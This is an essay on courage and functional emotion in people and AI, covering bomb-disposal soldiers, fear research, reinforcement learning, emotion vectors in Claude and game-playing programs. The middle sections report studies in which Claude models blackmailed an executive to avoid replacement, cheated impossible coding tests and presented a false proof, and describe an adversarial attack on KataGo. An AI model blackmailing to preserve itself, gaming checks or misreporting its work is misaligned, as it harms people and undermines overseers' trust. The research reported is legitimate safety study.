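Courage means acting for something valuable despite danger and, on most accounts, despite fear. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle places it between cowardice and rashness. He says brave people fear the right things to the right degree, and face them because it is noble. He thought someone who feared nothing, not even earthquakes or waves, would be mad or insensitive. He also doubted the courage of professional soldiers, who can look brave because they are skilled but are the first to run when the danger becomes too great for their skill.

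Stanley Rachman, a psychologist then at the University of London, studied British soldiers who defused bombs in Northern Ireland. *Development of Courage in Military Personnel in Training and Performance in Combat* (Rachman, 1982) reports that the soldiers dealt with 31,273 incidents between 1969 and September 1981, and that 17 of them died. Rachman adopted the psychologist Peter Lang's view that fear consists of what people do, what they say they feel, and how their bodies react, and that these three components don't always change together. On this view, people who go forward despite feeling afraid or showing bodily signs of fear are courageous, while those who go forward with neither are fearless.

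During one set of tours, seven operators reported no fear at any time and four reported high levels of it, yet nearly all the soldiers did their work successfully. In Rachman's terms, those four were courageous. A short specialised course gave novices about 80% of the confidence of experienced operators, and their confidence rose further after they had dealt with a real bomb, but not after hoaxes or false alarms. Rachman found that courage depends mostly on skill, confidence in that skill and the support of a close group, and that it tends to turn into fearlessness with practice.

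Rachman then compared soldiers who had won medals for gallantry with equally competent colleagues who had not. Both groups performed equally well in a laboratory stress test and reported little apprehension, but the medal-winners had lower heart rates during the hardest stages. He suggests that the medal-winners were, strictly speaking, fearless. So we can't infer from a medal for bravery that the person who received it had overcome fear.

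Training teaches people what to do and makes them less afraid, which fits Fletcher's idea that fear means "You have no plan". But it also fits the simpler idea that people are less afraid because they know training reduces the danger. And the four frightened operators had a plan and the skill to carry it out, so they were probably afraid of the bomb.

Uri Nili, Yadin Dudai and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel studied people overcoming fear in *Fear thou not* (2010). The 61 participants included 39 who were afraid of snakes and 22 others for comparison, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Courage*. Scientific American's *Snakes in the MRI Machine* reports that each volunteer lay in a brain scanner with a live snake, about a metre and a half long, strapped to a box on a conveyor belt behind their head. They could see the snake in a mirror and chose whether to bring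 it closer or move it away.

Volunteers who felt strong fear also showed strong bodily arousal when they moved the snake away. Live Science's *Brain's Courage Center Located* reports that when they brought it closer despite strong fear, their arousal was low. Activity also increased in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep in the front of the brain that the researchers think damps down the body's response. This explanation is tentative because the brain scans show only that the activity and the action occurred together. The experiment does show why skin conductance is an unreliable measure of fear. The Psychologist points out that researchers who use it to test phobia treatments could mistake courage for a cure. The same problem affects the gambling task, which uses skin conductance to measure emotion.

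### Danger, persistence and something to lose

A woman known to researchers as S.M. shows what can happen when people act without fear. A rare disease destroyed both of her amygdalae, brain structures that help people respond to threats. In a study published in 2011, Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop. She had always said that she hated snakes, but she held one for several minutes and repeatedly asked to touch larger and more dangerous ones. When they asked her why, she said she was curious. Threats from outside her body hardly frighten her, but she can still panic, as she did in a later experiment when she breathed air rich in carbon dioxide.

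S.M. knew that the snakes were dangerous, just as some of the gambling patients knew which decks were bad. Her knowledge did not hold her back, and she had no goal that made the risk worth taking, so few people would call her behaviour courageous. Courage seems to involve registering danger in a way that affects what one does, persisting when the goal is worth the risk, and having something of one's own to lose. These can come apart:

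| | Danger affects the choice | Persists because the goal warrants it | Has something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightened bomb-disposal operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Calm, decorated operator | Yes, with little fear | Yes | Yes |
| S.M. with the snakes | Hardly | No, she was only curious | Yes |
| Remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot | No, its operator judges the danger | No, its operator decides | No |

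The robot is a real example from Rachman's report, a small tracked vehicle that the soldiers called the "wheelbarrow" and could send up to a bomb instead of going themselves. The calm operators suggest that people can respond properly to danger and persist without feeling much fear. If so, a machine without fear might do both too, provided that it could estimate risks and weigh them against its goal, which the wheelbarrow could not do.

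Having something to lose is different because it is a fact about whoever takes the risk, not a skill. Aristotle thought it was central to courage. He says that death pains a brave person more the better his life has been, because he knows what he is giving up. Fear for one's own life also teaches caution, and S.M., whom attackers had threatened with a knife and with a gun, might have been safer with more fear. But when soldiers could send the wheelbarrow, it was useful because it had no life to lose. It could do part of a brave person's job without being brave, as long as someone else decided when the job was worth doing.

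## Does anything in AI systems do the work of emotion?

When somebody tells a chatbot that her dog died this morning, the chatbot could recognise grief in the message, express sympathy in its reply, have a functional emotion, or feel something. A functional emotion is an internal state that influences the chatbot's behaviour as sadness or concern would influence a person's. In people these four usually occur together, so we tend to infer all of them from one, but one can occur without another. An actor can express grief without feeling it. *The illusion of AI consciousness*, an essay by neuroscientists in The Transmitter, describes affective blindsight. People with damage to the brain's main visual area report not seeing a face they are shown, yet they can identify its expression more often than chance, and their bodies may react to it.

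When Fletcher says computers lack emotion, he mostly means that they lack its function of signalling trouble with a plan, so a machine with such a signal could be a counterexample even if it felt nothing.

### A learner without a body

The simplest candidate for a functional emotion is a number that marks an option as good or bad. Many reinforcement learning programs keep an estimate *V* of the reward they can expect from each option. When an option brings a reward *r*, the program updates the estimate:

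*V* ← *V* + α(*r* − *V*)

The difference *r* − *V* is the reward prediction error. It is positive when the result is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, determines how far each error moves the estimate.

Brains seem to compute something similar. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of neurons that release dopamine in monkeys' brains while the monkeys received drops of juice. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a signal such as a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the time it was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that this pattern matches the prediction error in a more elaborate version of the rule, which computer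 scientists had already developed for learning programs.

We can try the simple rule on the Iowa gambling task, the card game that Damasio's patients played badly. Decks A and B lose 25 per card on average, while C and D gain 25. The program starts with an estimate of 0 for every deck, uses α = 0.1, and always draws from the deck with the highest estimate, picking at random among ties. In an unlucky run, it starts with B, whose big loss comes on the ninth card, and then moves to A, which has penalties of 150 on the third card and 300 on the fifth.

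| Card | Payoff *r* | Estimate before | Prediction error | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, first | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| B, second | 100 | 10 | 90 | 19 |
| B, ninth | −1,150 | 57.0 | −1,207.0 | −63.7 |
| A, first | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| A, fifth | −200 | 20.9 | −220.9 | −1.2 |
| C, first | 50 | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| C, second | 50 | 5 | 45 | 9.5 |

The estimates for A and B are now negative, so the program moves on to C or D. Suppose it picks C and each of C's losses is 50. No card from C has a net payoff below zero, so C's estimate stays positive and the program keeps drawing from it. The program was down 300 after 14 cards from the bad decks, but the other 86 cards bring in about 2,150, so it finishes about 1,850 ahead.

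The program shows that a quick, learned signal of good or bad can steer choices towards the better decks without a body. In Damasio's theory, somatic markers do this job in the game. The program doesn't show that people play this way. It is also easy to mislead. If it had tried D first and lost 250 on the first card, its estimate for D would have dropped to −20 and it would never have tried D again. Practical learning systems avoid this by occasionally trying options that look worse. A programmer also decided that points count as good and gave the program its four options, whereas the guide facing the landslide has to think of her own.

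We can also make the program fail much as the patients did. If we reduce α to 0.01 for negative errors only, the ninth card lowers B's estimate from 57.0 to 44.9, and the program keeps choosing B. Presumably neither version feels anything, so one plays well and the other badly only because they learn differently from losses. This supports Maia and McClelland's caution about blaming the patients' choices on missing emotion.

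A prediction error is not the same as pleasure, even in a brain. Kent Berridge and colleagues found that rats with almost no dopamine stop seeking food but still make the facial movements rats make when they like a taste. Dopamine seems to have more to do with wanting than with liking. But prediction errors do have some connection with mood. In a 2014 study by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, people playing a gambling game reported feeling happier when they had recently done better than expected, and their total winnings mattered much less.

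Developers also use reward to train language models, but the reward comes from outside the model. As Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models, the training program adjusts the weights directly, so the model needs no internal representation of the reward. These updates happen only in training, so any functional emotions a model has during a conversation must be something else.

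### What emotional intelligence tests measure

Language models can answer many questions about emotion correctly. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave six models, including ChatGPT-4 and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists had designed for people. One question asks what a man is most likely to feel when his unpleasant supervisor leaves, and the best answer is relief. Others ask how to calm an upset colleague or how to think about one's own setback. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while people averaged 56% in the studies that originally validated the tests.

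Those people were mostly students, along with some university staff and online workers, so the models beat ordinary test-takers, not experts. The models may also have seen some of the questions in training, since the full text of several tests is online. But memorisation is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the models scored 86% on the test of regulating one's own emotions, where people scored 56%, and its questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of the tests, and the 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult.

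A bigger limitation is how the tests define a correct answer. Depending on the test, it is the answer experts chose or the one a psychological theory predicts. A model trained on a great deal of psychology can learn which answers psychologists approve of. In the regulation test, for example, your boss ignores your success on one project and complains that you neglected the others. You get full marks for choosing thoughts such as remembering the client's praise. A person who is furious with her boss may know that this would help and still be unable to do it. A model only has to choose the right option, so its score measures knowledge about regulating emotion, not whether it has any emotion to regulate.

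Damasio's patient Elliot shows that knowing how to handle social problems doesn't guarantee good judgement. He gave sensible answers when researchers asked him about such problems on paper, but he kept making bad decisions in his own life. To find out whether emotion, or something like it, influences what a model does, researchers have to look at its internal activity and its behaviour together.

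### Emotion vectors in Claude

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word itself. They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activity, which at each layer of the network is a long list of numbers for every token. For each emotion *e* they calculated a vector:

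*v*(*e*) = average activity on stories about *e* − average activity across all the emotions

If the activity were just two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for desperate characters and (3, 2) overall, the vector for "desperate" would be (2, 0). The researchers also removed patterns common in unemotional conversations, to get rid of influences unrelated to emotion.

To check that the vectors tracked meaning as well as words, the researchers measured them on messages that differed only in a number. In one, a user who feels great after taking a painkiller asks for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user sounded just as cheerful.

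The researchers then strengthened or weakened an emotion by adding its vector to the model's activity *h* as the model worked, a technique called steering:

*h* ← *h* + *s* × *N* × *u*(*e*)

Here *u*(*e*) is the emotion's vector scaled to length 1, *N* is the typical length of the activity at that layer, and *s* is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector about 5% as long as the typical activity, and a negative strength reverses the vector's direction.

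In one test, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant at a fictional company and read emails revealing that it would soon be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. The researchers used an early version because the finished model too often recognised the situation as a test. The model tried to blackmail the executive in 22% of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at strength 0.05 raised this to 72%, while steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Under strong steering towards "angry", the model told the whole company about the affair and so gave up its only leverage, as an enraged person might.

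In another test, the model had to write code that met impossible requirements. It could admit failure, or cheat by writing code that passed the checks without doing the job. As the steering strength for "desperate" went from −0.1 to 0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. In an unsteered run, the activity for "desperate" increased as repeated attempts failed, and fell once the model found a trick that worked.

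This last pattern is close to Fletcher's account of fear as a signal to look for a new plan. In Claude, a state that grows as attempts fail makes the model more likely to try something drastic. Claude's new plan was bad, as people's plans can be when they are frightened.

Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions but do not infer that the model feels them, and they leave open whether any AI system could have experiences. A person who gets terrible news stays sad for a while, even when reading something cheerful. Claude's vectors mostly represent whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers found no convincing sign of a lasting mood, though the model can reactivate the same emotion by looking back at earlier text. It also uses the same vectors for the user, for characters in stories and for itself. The model represents emotion much as a novelist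 keeps track of what her characters feel, and the assistant called Claude is one of those characters. It has no heart rate or hormones, and it learned about emotion from text.

### Do the results hold up?

Hollowell (2026) reproduced part of this work in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*. He generated a new set of 205,200 stories and ran them through a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. In both Gemma and Claude, the emotion vectors differed mainly by how pleasant the emotion was. This dimension correlated with people's ratings of pleasantness at 0.72 in Gemma and 0.81 in Claude. A second dimension, from calm to excited, appeared in Gemma only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. He didn't test whether the vectors influence behaviour.

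Two other papers tested this in different models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed the behaviour of models with as few as 124 million weights. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), three judges who didn't know the direction of steering agreed that the emotional tone had shifted as intended, although steering towards anger produced mostly garbled swearing. These results suggest that emotion vectors are common in language models, but they don't independently confirm the most striking findings, on blackmail and cheating, which come from Anthropic's tests of its own model.

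Hollowell also found much of the structure in Gemma's fixed representations of single words, before the network had processed any context. This fits the common objection that models only reproduce human descriptions of emotion. "Grief" and "sorrow" occur in similar sentences, so a text predictor will treat them as similar whether or not it has anything like grief.

Sofroniew and colleagues agree that the vectors come from human text, but argue that they can still cause harm. The model acts by working out what the assistant would do, so representing the assistant as desperate changes how the model behaves. A blackmail email harms its victim even if an AI agent sent it because it was playing a desperate character.

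Because these states have a human origin, they may not suit a machine. Our fears developed in animals that can starve or be eaten, and a person about to die has reason to take desperate measures. A model that picks up this pattern from stories may apply it where that reason is missing. In one coding session, the activity for "desperate" rose when Claude noticed how much of its token allowance it had used, although running out would only have left the work unfinished.

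Peiris (2026) suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that the vectors may instead track types of situation, such as having few options left or working under surveillance, and only look like emotions because people describe such situations in emotional language. Peiris, a cosmologist at Cambridge, bases this on the safety report for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. When that model was trying to prove something unprovable, activity of the "desperate" vector rose during its honest attempts and dropped when it settled on a trivial way out. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a proof that was wrong. This fits Peiris's explanation because the model's situation had changed from having no way forward to having one, even though it hadn't succeeded.

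Peiris also suggests measuring the emotion vectors during two episodes in which the same model concealed what it had done. Anthropic analysed these episodes with a different method, which detected concepts such as concealment and avoiding suspicion. If the emotion vectors are flat during those episodes, some of what drives the model's worst behaviour lies outside them, and developers who monitor only for desperation will miss it.

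This matters a lot for safety but less for the argument with Fletcher. A state that signals that options are running out and pushes a system towards a new course of action does what he says fear does, whether we call it an emotion or a representation of the situation.

### What else emotions do

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) think that an emotion has to do more than this. It must reorganise how a system works, though they don't require a body or conscious feeling. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and prepares to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. According to Goldenberg and Gross, Claude's vectors change what it writes just as any other part of the context does, but the computation for each token keeps the same fixed structure.

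They are right about a single token, but a model that reasons before it answers can use more or fewer tokens. In the safety report that Peiris discusses, steering Mythos Preview towards negative emotions made it deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, and steering it towards positive ones did the opposite. In an experiment by Han and colleagues that Williams describes, researchers trained a small model on a maze with good and bad squares. Then, while the model worked on other problems, they strengthened the activity that had accompanied reaching a bad square. The model became less confident, refused more requests and got stuck repeatedly correcting itself. So these states can change how long a model thinks as well as what it concludes. But the researchers induced them, and nobody has yet shown that they arise naturally and then hold a model's attention on a threat for as long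 as the threat lasts.

Han and colleagues interpret their result as a signal of how well the model is doing relative to its goals. This closely resembles how Oatley and Johnson-Laird, and Fletcher, explain emotion. Williams objects that such a signal need not be pleasant or unpleasant, since a cool-headed chess player can know that she is losing without minding much. This is a good reason to doubt that the model suffers. It also suggests that even people can sometimes monitor a plan without emotion, although Fletcher considers this monitoring the function of emotion.

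Williams would be more impressed if a model acted to change its own state, as someone with a headache takes a painkiller to feel better without treating the cause. None of the studies he reviews tested for this. The closest was an experiment by Ren and colleagues, who gave models a command for ending a conversation. Models used it more in the kinds of conversation that they separately rated as making them less happy, though the link was much weaker in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model might simply have learned which topics are inappropriate, and so both end conversations about them and describe those conversations as sad. Models' reports about their own states are also unreliable. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that an earlier Claude model once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

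### A body to look after

Damasio has a more basic objection to feeling in language models. In a 2019 article, Kingson Man and Damasio argued that feelings evolved to serve homeostasis, the regulation that keeps a body's internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within the range it needs to survive. Hunger is unpleasant because a body without food will die. A language model has no such conditions to regulate, so on this view things cannot go well or badly for it in the way they can for an animal. Barrett's theory also counts against feeling in language models, because a language model has learned concepts of emotion but has no bodily sensations to interpret with them.

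Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft materials full of sensors. These robots would be vulnerable to damage and would have to monitor and protect themselves. Man and Damasio thought such machines might develop something equivalent to feeling and might also behave more intelligently.

The regulation itself is easy to express as a reward. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed in 2014 that an animal finds something rewarding to the extent that it brings the body closer to its ideal state. If *D* is the distance from that state, the reward is

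*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

Suppose a robot works best with its battery at 80%. If the charge is 30%, adding 20 points reduces its distance from the ideal from 50 to 30, for a reward of 20. If the charge is already 80%, the same 20 points take it past the ideal, and the reward is −20. The value of charging depends on the robot's condition, just as food is pleasant when we are hungry and much less so when we are full. In the program that played the card game, 100 points counted the same however many it already had.

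In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested whether vulnerability can help a machine learn. They built small neural networks that classified pictures of clothes and handwritten digits, and set them up so that the objects a network dealt with could speed up or slow down its learning. When the researchers kept changing which label went with which picture, these networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. This is some evidence that having something to maintain helps a system cope with change, although relabelling pictures is a very simple kind of change.

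None of this shows that a system needs a vulnerable body for its states to do the work of emotion. The card-playing program and Claude both have internal signals that influence their choices, and neither has a body. Having something to maintain also doesn't seem to be enough for feeling. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery runs low, and hardly anyone thinks it feels hungry. Man and Damasio could answer that it regulates one quantity by a simple rule, while an animal continually represents the state of its whole body. That distinction may be right, but it makes feeling depend on how a system represents and regulates itself, and machines could in principle do that too.

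### Courage in current agents

The cases of the bomb-disposal soldiers and S.M. suggest that courage involves letting danger affect what one does, persisting when the goal is worth it, and having something to lose. Current AI agents have some of this.

Danger does affect what AI systems do. The overdose message changed Claude's internal state, and the negative emotions that made Mythos Preview deliberate more also made it less destructive. Weakening such a state can make a model reckless. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Sonnet 4.5 away from "nervous", it blackmailed the executive more often and expressed few moral doubts, a little like S.M. with the snakes. These responses are still much less dependable than a trained soldier's, since a fairly small change to the model's activity can alter them so much.

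Agents can also persist, but not always at the right thing. In one of the impossible coding tasks, the unsteered model cheated in 30% of runs. In one run where it didn't cheat, it tried several honest approaches and then reported that the time limit was probably too strict. A person who did this in front of a demanding boss might deserve some credit for courage. When steered towards "desperate", the model cheated every time. It was still persisting, but at passing the checks rather than writing the working code the user wanted. People chose the agent's task, as they did for the remote-controlled robot that soldiers sent up to bombs, but the agent had more to decide for itself.

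The hardest claim to support is that an agent has something to lose. In the blackmail test, the assistant wrote as if replacement meant death. But the company was fictional, and replacing one assistant need not destroy the model behind it, which can run in many copies and be restarted later. Shutting a model down for good would be a loss to it only if it has interests of its own, and its behaviour in this test can't establish that. The test does give a reason for caution about Man and Damasio's proposal. A model with no body to protect already attempted blackmail to avoid being replaced, and a machine designed to protect itself might be more likely to do so.

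## Can AI systems change strategy when the situation is new?

Persistence is useful only while the plan is still good. Once a landslide has buried the path, the guide has to find another route from what little she can see. Many critics think people handle such changes well with little data, whereas AI does well when conditions are stable and data are plentiful.

Fletcher told Ohio State Alumni Magazine that a computer gets smarter with more data, but that "99 percent of the time in life, there isn't enough data". He thinks neurons evolved to make plans anyway, and that this is why Army Special Operations would never send AI on a mission by itself. In an article for Big Think, he discusses exceptional information, an Army manual's term for unusual news, such as a fresh threat or an unnoticed opportunity, that could decide whether the current operation succeeds. For the guide, the landslide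 is exceptional information. According to the manual, recognising such information takes initiative, which Fletcher says nobody can program or reduce to recognising patterns.

Gerd Gigerenzer, the psychologist who estimated the extra road deaths after 11 September, makes a similar claim for a different reason. In *One Data Point Can Beat Big Data*, a book excerpt in Behavioral Scientist, he argues that complicated algorithms work best when a problem is well defined, conditions are stable and data are abundant. He calls this the stable-world principle. Google Flu Trends, his example, used internet searches to estimate how many visits to the doctor were for flu. It missed the swine flu of 2009 because it had learned that flu comes in winter. Google then made the algorithm more complicated, and from August 2011 to September 2013 it overestimated flu visits in 100 of 108 weeks. Gigerenzer's group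 tried a much simpler rule, predicting that each week's figure would be the same as the previous week's. Over eight years, the rule's average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends.

The simple rule does well because it doesn't rely on out-of-date data. But a computer can follow it as easily as a person can, and Gigerenzer recommends such rules as a design for AI. His evidence concerns the danger of fitting a complicated model to old data, so it doesn't show a difference between human minds and computers.

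Among writers on military command, Hunter and Bowen come closest to claiming a difference in kind. In *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, they argue that machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases, while commanders in war need abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a surprising fact. A commander who sees that the enemy has left a damaged bridge unrepaired, for example, might conclude that the enemy doesn't intend to come back that way. Hunter and Bowen say more data or computing power will not turn induction into abduction. However, a system need not reason the way it learned. Training a language model is inductive, but the trained model can suggest reasons why nobody has repaired the bridge, although only a test can show whether those suggestions are any good.

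Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, are more cautious. They divide a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech lists as data, prediction, judgement about what to do given one's goals and values, and action. Machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of good data and clear judgement, just as cheaper printers raise the demand for ink. Both may be lacking in war, so they expect armies that use more AI to depend more on people. Brenner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, adds that an enemy can corrupt or fake the data, and concludes that AI will improve planning and short-term forecasts without ending strategic surprise. But missing and false data mislead people too, and human analysts have often failed to foresee attacks.

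A situation can be new because nobody has seen the exact position before, an opponent does something odd, the rules are unknown, or nobody has listed the options. AI systems cope with some of these cases much better than others.

### How game programs find their own strategies

Go is a stable world in Gigerenzer's sense, since the rules never change and both players see the whole board. But the game has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so almost every serious game reaches positions that nobody has played before, and a program can't rely on memory alone.

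AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016. It combined neural networks with search. In the simpler version that DeepMind published the next year, a single network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability *P* for each legal move, which reflects how promising the move looks at first sight, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The program then explores possible continuations. At each step it tries the move with the highest

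score = *Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *Q* is the average value of the positions the move has led to so far, *n* is how many times the search has tried the move, *N* is how many times it has tried all the moves from this position in total, and *c* sets how strongly the search favors moves it has tried less often.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has tried the obvious move, with *P* = 0.6, 25 times, for an average value of 0.10. Its score is 0.10 + 0.6 × 5/26, or about 0.22. A strange move with *P* = 0.05 that the search has never tried starts with *Q* = 0 and scores 0.05 × 5/1 = 0.25, so the program tries it next. If it leads to a position worth 0.4, its score rises to about 0.53 and the search keeps returning to it. If it leads to one worth −0.4, the search goes back to the obvious move. After many trials, the program plays the move it has tried most. Training then adjusts the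 network to predict both how often the search tried each move and who won, which makes the next search better.

The original AlphaGo first learned from about 30 million positions in human games, but it did more than imitate them. Its 37th move in the second game against Lee was one that it estimated a person would choose only once in 10,000 times, and some commentators thought it was a mistake. The 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. Its successor AlphaZero also mastered chess and shogi, and MuZero searched using a model of the game that it had learned, rather than rules supplied by programmers.

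Chess programs have learned strategies that nobody taught them, although people defined what counted as winning. Fletcher and Benveniste accept in *Narrative Creativity* that these programs improve by playing each other, because a program can detect when it has won. They don't think this extends to stories or inventions, where success is harder to detect.

Poker adds hidden information and rewards unpredictability. In his Big Think article, Fletcher says that American pilots in the Second World War who flew by the book were easy targets for German aces. A poker player who bets only on strong cards is predictable in the same way. Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2019, learned six-player poker by playing copies of itself and tracking regret, the extra amount that each alternative action would have won. If its running totals in some situation are 30 for calling, 10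 for raising and −20 for folding, it calls 75% of the time, raises 25% of the time and never folds. Over many hands the totals change, and the average strategy becomes hard to exploit. In 10,000 hands against professionals, Pluribus won nearly five big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) per 100 hands. It also often opened a betting round in a way most experts had considered a mistake.

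The poker program Pluribus played much the same mix of moves against every opponent, whereas human professionals look for a rival's weaknesses and change tactics to exploit them. Pluribus shows that a program can cope with unfamiliar opponents without adapting to them, but this works only where one strategy is good against nearly everyone.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then move simultaneously. A program trained only against copies of itself might develop habits that make no sense to human allies. Researchers at Meta therefore had Cicero, published in 2022, learn from tens of thousands of human games, including the players' messages. Cicero used the board and the conversation to predict what each player would do, chose its own moves in response, and wrote messages to fit them. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average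 and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game.

### A hole in the strongest Go programs

Lee won the fourth game against AlphaGo with a move that the program had rated extremely unlikely, and AlphaGo's evaluation of its position didn't drop until several moves later. Later programs became much stronger, but in 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found that they had a worse weakness. The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, then among the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though amateurs could beat the attacker.

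It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo plays as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the researchers, learned the technique and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then added positions of this kind to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: this added training, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different network architecture. Newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of games against them, respectively, mostly with variations on the ring.

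Gigerenzer's principle can't explain this failure, because Go is an extremely stable world and KataGo's developers could generate as much data as they wanted. KataGo failed because its practice games hardly ever contained such rings. To that extent the critics are right that a learned system can be superb in familiar territory and helpless just outside it. KataGo's weights also stay fixed while it plays, so it couldn't learn from losing the first game before it played the second, whereas a professional would soon learn to watch for rings. But the attacker found the trick by playing an enormous number of games against an opponent that could not change. Nobody can do this to a person, so we don't know what similar weaknesses human experts have. KataGo's weakness has remained after several attempts to fix it, which is some evidence that the problem is a lasting one for programs of this type.

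### Games without instructions

A Go program is given its possible moves and the winning condition from the start. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, provides neither. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to act, see what changes, work out the rules and the goal, and then carry out a plan. People with no preparation solved all the games.

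The score compares how many actions the system and a person need. The human standard for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. A system that takes 20 actions where the person took 10 gets 0.25, and one that takes 100 gets 0.01, so trying everything is no way to a high score. Only actions count, which means that a model can think for as long as it likes between moves. At launch, no leading model reached 1%. The best result was 0.37%, or 0.50% in a version of the paper that ARC Prize revised in April.

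| Model | ARC Prize's own setup | With the developer's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March, revised in April) | 0.50% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The figure for Opus 4.8 comes from Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, a newsletter article that called the 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol both "scandalously bad and scandalously good". The gap between the two columns is largely about memory. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the program that connects the model to the game, called a harness, decides what the model can still see of earlier ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning from move to move and summarised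 old material instead of cutting it off. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company reports that in one game where no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard, GPT-5.6 Sol then solved all six. (Since 38.3 is about five times 7.8 and not three, OpenAI was presumably starting from a different baseline.)

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both setups itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. If every level had scored the same, that would mean Astra used about 26% more actions than the human standard. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all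 work under the same conditions. The higher score is a better measure of what a complete AI system can do, since people also rely on memory when they learn a game. EconoTimes still reported the same two scores in late October 2026.

François Chollet, who created the benchmark, accepts general settings that any customer can use but, with good reason, rejects harnesses built for these particular games. With a hand-made harness, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they didn't, so most of the skill had come from the builders.

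Developers might also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, although this doesn't show that Anthropic trained it on the games themselves. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning says this pattern fits training on the genre. Astra came out even later, so the same doubt applies to its score.

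Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that computers can't act intelligently without a lot of data about the situation. Each game gives the player very little information, and Astra now completes most of them about as efficiently as a capable human beginner. It also has to find out what the goal is, which takes some of the initiative that Fletcher says nobody can program. The benchmark doesn't include an opponent who changes the situation on purpose.

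### Simulated wars

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three language models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, played war games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. There were 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Any action at the nuclear level carried a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that made it more extreme, and the other side couldn't tell that it was an accident.

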